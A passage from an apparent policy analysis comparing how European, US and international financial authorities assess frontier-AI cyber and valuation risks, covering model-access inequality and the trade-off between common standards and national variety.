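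The method in the advisers' report covers lending and trading as well as hacking, whereas the June warning's definition of "frontier" includes only models that can materially affect cyber operations. The report is therefore the better guide to risks that build up slowly, while the warning is more useful to a bank that has to decide what to repair this month.

### The ECB and two national central banks

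The ECB's ranking changed during 2026. In its May review, the ECB put geoeconomic stress first and described cyber threats as one of the factors amplifying it. Part of its evidence was a count of *Financial Times* articles containing words linked to cyber attacks. The count is an easy way to track concern about attacks, but it can rise because journalists have become more interested, even if attacks have not increased.

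By November, the ECB listed AI valuations first among the risks, followed by government finances and geoeconomic tensions. It thought euro area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI asset prices, but could suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-banks. Euro area investors are also becoming more exposed because technology companies now borrow in euros to build AI infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

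This ranking is consistent with the ESRB's warning, because the ECB surveyed the whole financial system and the warning dealt only with cyber risk. One of the November review's special features also covered the cyber threat. The feature on AI adoption found that financial firms could share a risk even when they used AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If a bank uses a provider's model to detect fraud and an asset manager uses the same model to choose investments, one outage can stop both activities.

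The ECB also supervises the euro area's largest banks, so it can do more than publish a review. On 7 July its supervisors published a letter telling these banks to assess the new threat without delay and produce a detailed action plan by 31 October. The UK authorities' joint statement in May set no such deadline. A deadline makes it easy for supervisors to identify banks that have not written a plan, although the plans they receive may still be poor.

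*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest supervisory review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. The 92% is hard to interpret because a deficiency could be minor, and a thorough supervisor will find one at almost any bank. The scores are more worrying because they suggest that many banks were struggling with their existing technology when the ESRB was asking them to patch it faster.

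In *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), the Banco de España examined what restricting access to frontier models could achieve. It accepted that giving defenders a head start might reduce the danger, but argued that attacks could still spread worldwide if large parts of the network remained vulnerable. It suggested the Financial Stability Board as a forum for coordination.

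The Dutch central bank paid more attention to how risks combine. It warned in the spring that cyber threats, geopolitical tension and private credit were making one another worse, and that AI was shortening the time firms have to respond to an attack, according to GRC Report's *Dutch Central Bank Warns Cyber Threats, Private Credit & Geopolitical Conflict*. Both central banks have seats on the ESRB, so their analysis contributes to its judgement and is not a separate check on it.

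### The United States

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) sees its job differently. In December 2025 its chair, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, noted that the law doesn't define "financial stability". The council would therefore also examine whether regulation was weakening economic growth and how to strengthen economic security, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Financial stability council to focus on regulatory burden, economic security* (2025).

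The 2025 annual report followed this approach. Its priorities included a resilient market for US government bonds, lighter supervision and the responsible use of AI to strengthen stability. According to the U.S. Treasury, Bessent told Congress that earlier reports had described nearly every major market and sector as a vulnerability. The criticism is reasonable, because a list that includes almost everything doesn't help anyone decide what to do first. But without a ranked list of threats, readers have less evidence of how dangerous the council thinks AI is.

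The council set up a working group on AI alongside groups on markets, households and crisis preparation. PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI* reports that the AI group's tasks were to find valuable uses of AI for government agencies and to support discussion between regulators and industry. The council also held four roundtables with financial firms, technology companies and regulators. The U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* reports that they covered cyber security and financial stability, as well as how firms could get more value from AI.

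Firms at a roundtable know where AI is saving them money and where it is failing. But they also have reasons to play down risks that might lead to new rules, so the council needs other evidence too. The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026) records that members heard about the roundtables in a closed session. Members also heard about a crisis exercise that several agencies had held, but it was about geopolitical risk.

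The Mythos results came after the FSOC's December 2025 report but before the FPC's June 2026 judgement, so comparing the two would be unfair. In December 2025 the FPC was also treating AI mainly as an investment risk. But the July meeting came after the Mythos results, and it contrasts sharply with the ESRB's "severe" rating that summer.

The FSOC has little direct power over AI, because Congress designed the council's power over individual non-bank companies for financial firms, not AI developers. The council's members can do more through their own agencies, which supervise American banks. Other parts of the US government can restrict who uses a model, which no European financial authority can do for a model built in California.

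### The Financial Stability Board and the IMF

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international bodies. It assessed AI's effects on financial stability in 2024, and in October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how firms use AI. Totals from different countries are hard to compare without shared definitions, because one country might count every chatbot as AI adoption while another counts only systems that make decisions.

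In June 2026 the FSB (2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. Four cover governance, six cover managing AI systems from development to use, and two cover cyber security, technology and suppliers. The FSB "strongly encouraged" boards to refer to the practices, but did not intend to create a new international standard, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. It planned to publish the final version later in the year for the G20, a group of large economies.

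These practices mostly address a firm's own use of AI, so a bank that followed the first ten perfectly could still lose its payment system to an attack by a criminal using a stolen AI model.

The FSB's priorities shifted toward frontier AI between April and August. In April, its chair, Andrew Bailey, named government bonds, asset valuations and private credit as the main concerns (Mondo Visione, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026). In May, Anthropic briefed the FSB on Mythos Preview. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) uses that briefing as the starting point for comparing Spain, the EU and the United States. In his next letter, published on 31 August, Bailey called cyber risk from frontier AI the most immediate concern.

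Bailey's two-page letter went beyond advice to banks. He asked authorities to support the safe release of AI models, according to the FSB (2026). He also said that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, Seers reports. The letter also covered the financing of AI. Cross-investment between AI companies and cloud providers could carry a shock from one market to another, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026).

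Bailey also chairs the FPC, so the letter's similarity to the FPC's view is unsurprising and adds little independent support. The letter matters more for its audience of finance ministers, who, unlike bank supervisors, can change laws and negotiate with one another over access to models.

The IMF focused on how an attack could damage firms' finances. In May 2026 it warned that extreme losses from cyber incidents could "trigger funding strains, raise solvency concerns, and disrupt broader markets", according to Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026).

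The IMF assumed that some attacks would succeed and gave priority to limiting how far they spread. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a longer note from June (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), called the extent of that spread the "blast radius" of a breach.

Suppose a payment system can cope with losing up to 5% of its payments on any day. Ten attacks on different days that each stopped 2% would be expensive but manageable, while a single attack that stopped 20% would be a crisis, even though the same number of payments would fail. A bank that divides its network into separate sections may therefore do more for financial stability than one that spends the same money on keeping a few more intruders out. Dividing the network also makes the bank's daily work more awkward, so supervisors may have to insist on it.

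| Body | AI risk it stresses most | Main evidence | Events it describes | How often it returns to the subject | What it can make others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPC | Cyber attacks | AISI and METR tests, surveys | Three scenarios, by speed of progress and repair | Quarterly | UK regulators must comply or explain |
| ESRB | Cyber attacks | AISI tests, reports on new models | Three scenarios, by type of attacker | Quarterly | Recipients of a recommendation must act or explain |
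| ECB | Fall in AI valuations | Market data, surveys, bank supervision | Sudden fall in AI asset prices | Review twice a year | Large euro area banks must meet its supervisory requirements |
| FSOC | No clear ranking; stresses AI's uses | Industry roundtables, agency staff | Private exercise on geopolitical risk | Annual report and meetings | Non-bank financial firms can be put under the Federal Reserve |
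| FSB | Cyber attacks | Members' experience, developer briefing | Disorderly fall in markets | Letters before G20 meetings | Nothing legally binding |
| IMF | Spread of cyber attacks | Staff analysis | Losses that spread to funding and markets | Papers in May and June 2026 | Nothing legally binding on this subject |

### Unequal access to the models

Access to a frontier model affects both what a committee knows and how well its banks can defend themselves. AISI could test Mythos Preview directly, so the FPC had evidence from its own government. The ESRB had to rely mostly on what AISI and the developers published.

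European banks were at a similar disadvantage because developers at first gave access to their models mainly to institutions in the United States. CPO Magazine reported that the European Commission and finance ministers asked Anthropic for access to Mythos in the spring and did not get it, while several large American banks already had it. OpenAI offered a comparable model to dozens of European organisations.

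Anthropic later gave some EU institutions access, but not in every member state. According to the ESRB's July analysis, the company then withdrew access to its latest models, citing American export controls that limited them to US nationals. As this episode shows, a bank can quickly lose a tool through a decision made abroad, which is why the ESRB treats dependence on foreign developers as a financial stability risk. The ESRB could name only one prominent developer based in the EU, the French company Mistral.

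A delay in access is most dangerous once a patch is public and attackers can study it. Suppose a supplier gives banks in its early-access programme a patch ten days before its public release, and they need those ten days to test and install it. Other banks get the patch on the day of release and need just as long. If attackers take one day to turn the patch into an attack, the first group is already protected, but the second is exposed for nine days.

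Disruption at unprotected banks would also affect the protected ones. If a French bank outside the programme had to stop its payments, an American bank expecting $500 million from it that afternoon could run short of cash. The United States therefore has a financial reason to help foreign banks defend themselves, even if it regards the best models as a national security asset.

Wider access would also make leaks more likely. Governments could limit that risk, as they could within one country, by giving access to software suppliers, wherever they are based, rather than to individual banks. A small Portuguese bank would then benefit from the suppliers' repairs without having to guard a dangerous model.

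### Home developers and legal duties

Countries that host AI developers gain jobs, tax revenue and influence from them, so they lose more when a release is delayed. Suppose a one-month delay would cost a developer $1 billion in sales and save banks worldwide $2 billion in losses, including $500 million in the developer's own country. The delay would benefit the world overall, but a government that counts only its own country's gains and losses would oppose it. A country without a developer has the opposite incentive, and might ask for restrictions whose costs fall mostly on other countries.

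The assessments also differ partly because of legal duties. The FPC must put stability first and then support growth, whereas Bessent treats growth and economic security as foundations of stability. Under Bessent's approach, a bank that adopts AI slowly can look like a risk, because it may become less competitive and less able to detect fraud. The two committees could therefore agree on all the facts, including test results, and still give banks different advice.

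The EU also regulates developers directly. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and sets stricter rules for those that pose systemic risk. The ESRB suggested that authorities could address some of its concerns through how they interpret and enforce the Act. But if a developer responded by keeping a model out of Europe, European banks would lose access to it, while criminals elsewhere could still use it against them.

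### The case for common standards

The argument for common standards is that banks in many countries use the same software, clouds and AI models. A weak bank or supplier in one country can therefore cause trouble in another, and no national authority can require all of them to improve. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes Bailey as writing that "the risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders."

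Common standards would also save work. If 30 authorities each sent a cloud company 200 questions, its staff would have to answer 6,000. If the authorities agreed on 150 shared questions and each added 50 of its own, the total would fall to 1,650. Security staff could spend the time saved on repairs, and the authorities could compare the answers.

Small banks might gain the most from shared work. The ESRB points out that many defensive costs do not vary with a bank's size. A security system that costs €2 million a year takes 0.02% of revenue at a bank with revenue of €10 billion, but 4% at one with €50 million. An agreed international test of the system would at least spare the small bank from paying for its own test.

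### The case for national variety

Common standards take time to agree and may be too weak by the time everyone accepts them. The FSB consulted on its sound practices in June and planned to finish them later in the year, while the ECB could write to its banks in July and demand plans by October. By December, some people thought even Europe was too slow. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action against big technology companies that patch their products poorly.

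National financial systems also differ. A country whose payments run through one central system may first need a backup for it, while one with hundreds of small banks may need to help them find engineers. Different approaches also let authorities learn from one another. If the ECB's deadline led banks to repair flaws faster than British banks did under the joint statement, the PRA would have a good reason to set deadlines too.

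The strongest argument for variety is that committees can all make the same mistake, just as banks can when they share a model. Suppose five committees each have a 20% chance of missing a new danger. If they use independent evidence, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but if they all rely on the same test, all five will miss it once in five. The FPC and the ESRB both rely on AISI, which is a mild version of this problem.

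Authorities gain little from 30 definitions of a cyber incident, and a bank under attack should not have to fill in 30 forms. Authorities gain more from testing models separately and reaching their own judgements. The EU already has a framework through which financial authorities share information during a major cross-border cyber incident, and the FSB could help to build a wider one, starting with a single form for reporting the theft of an AI model or a flaw in software that many banks use. Governments would still have to agree on who may see the reports.
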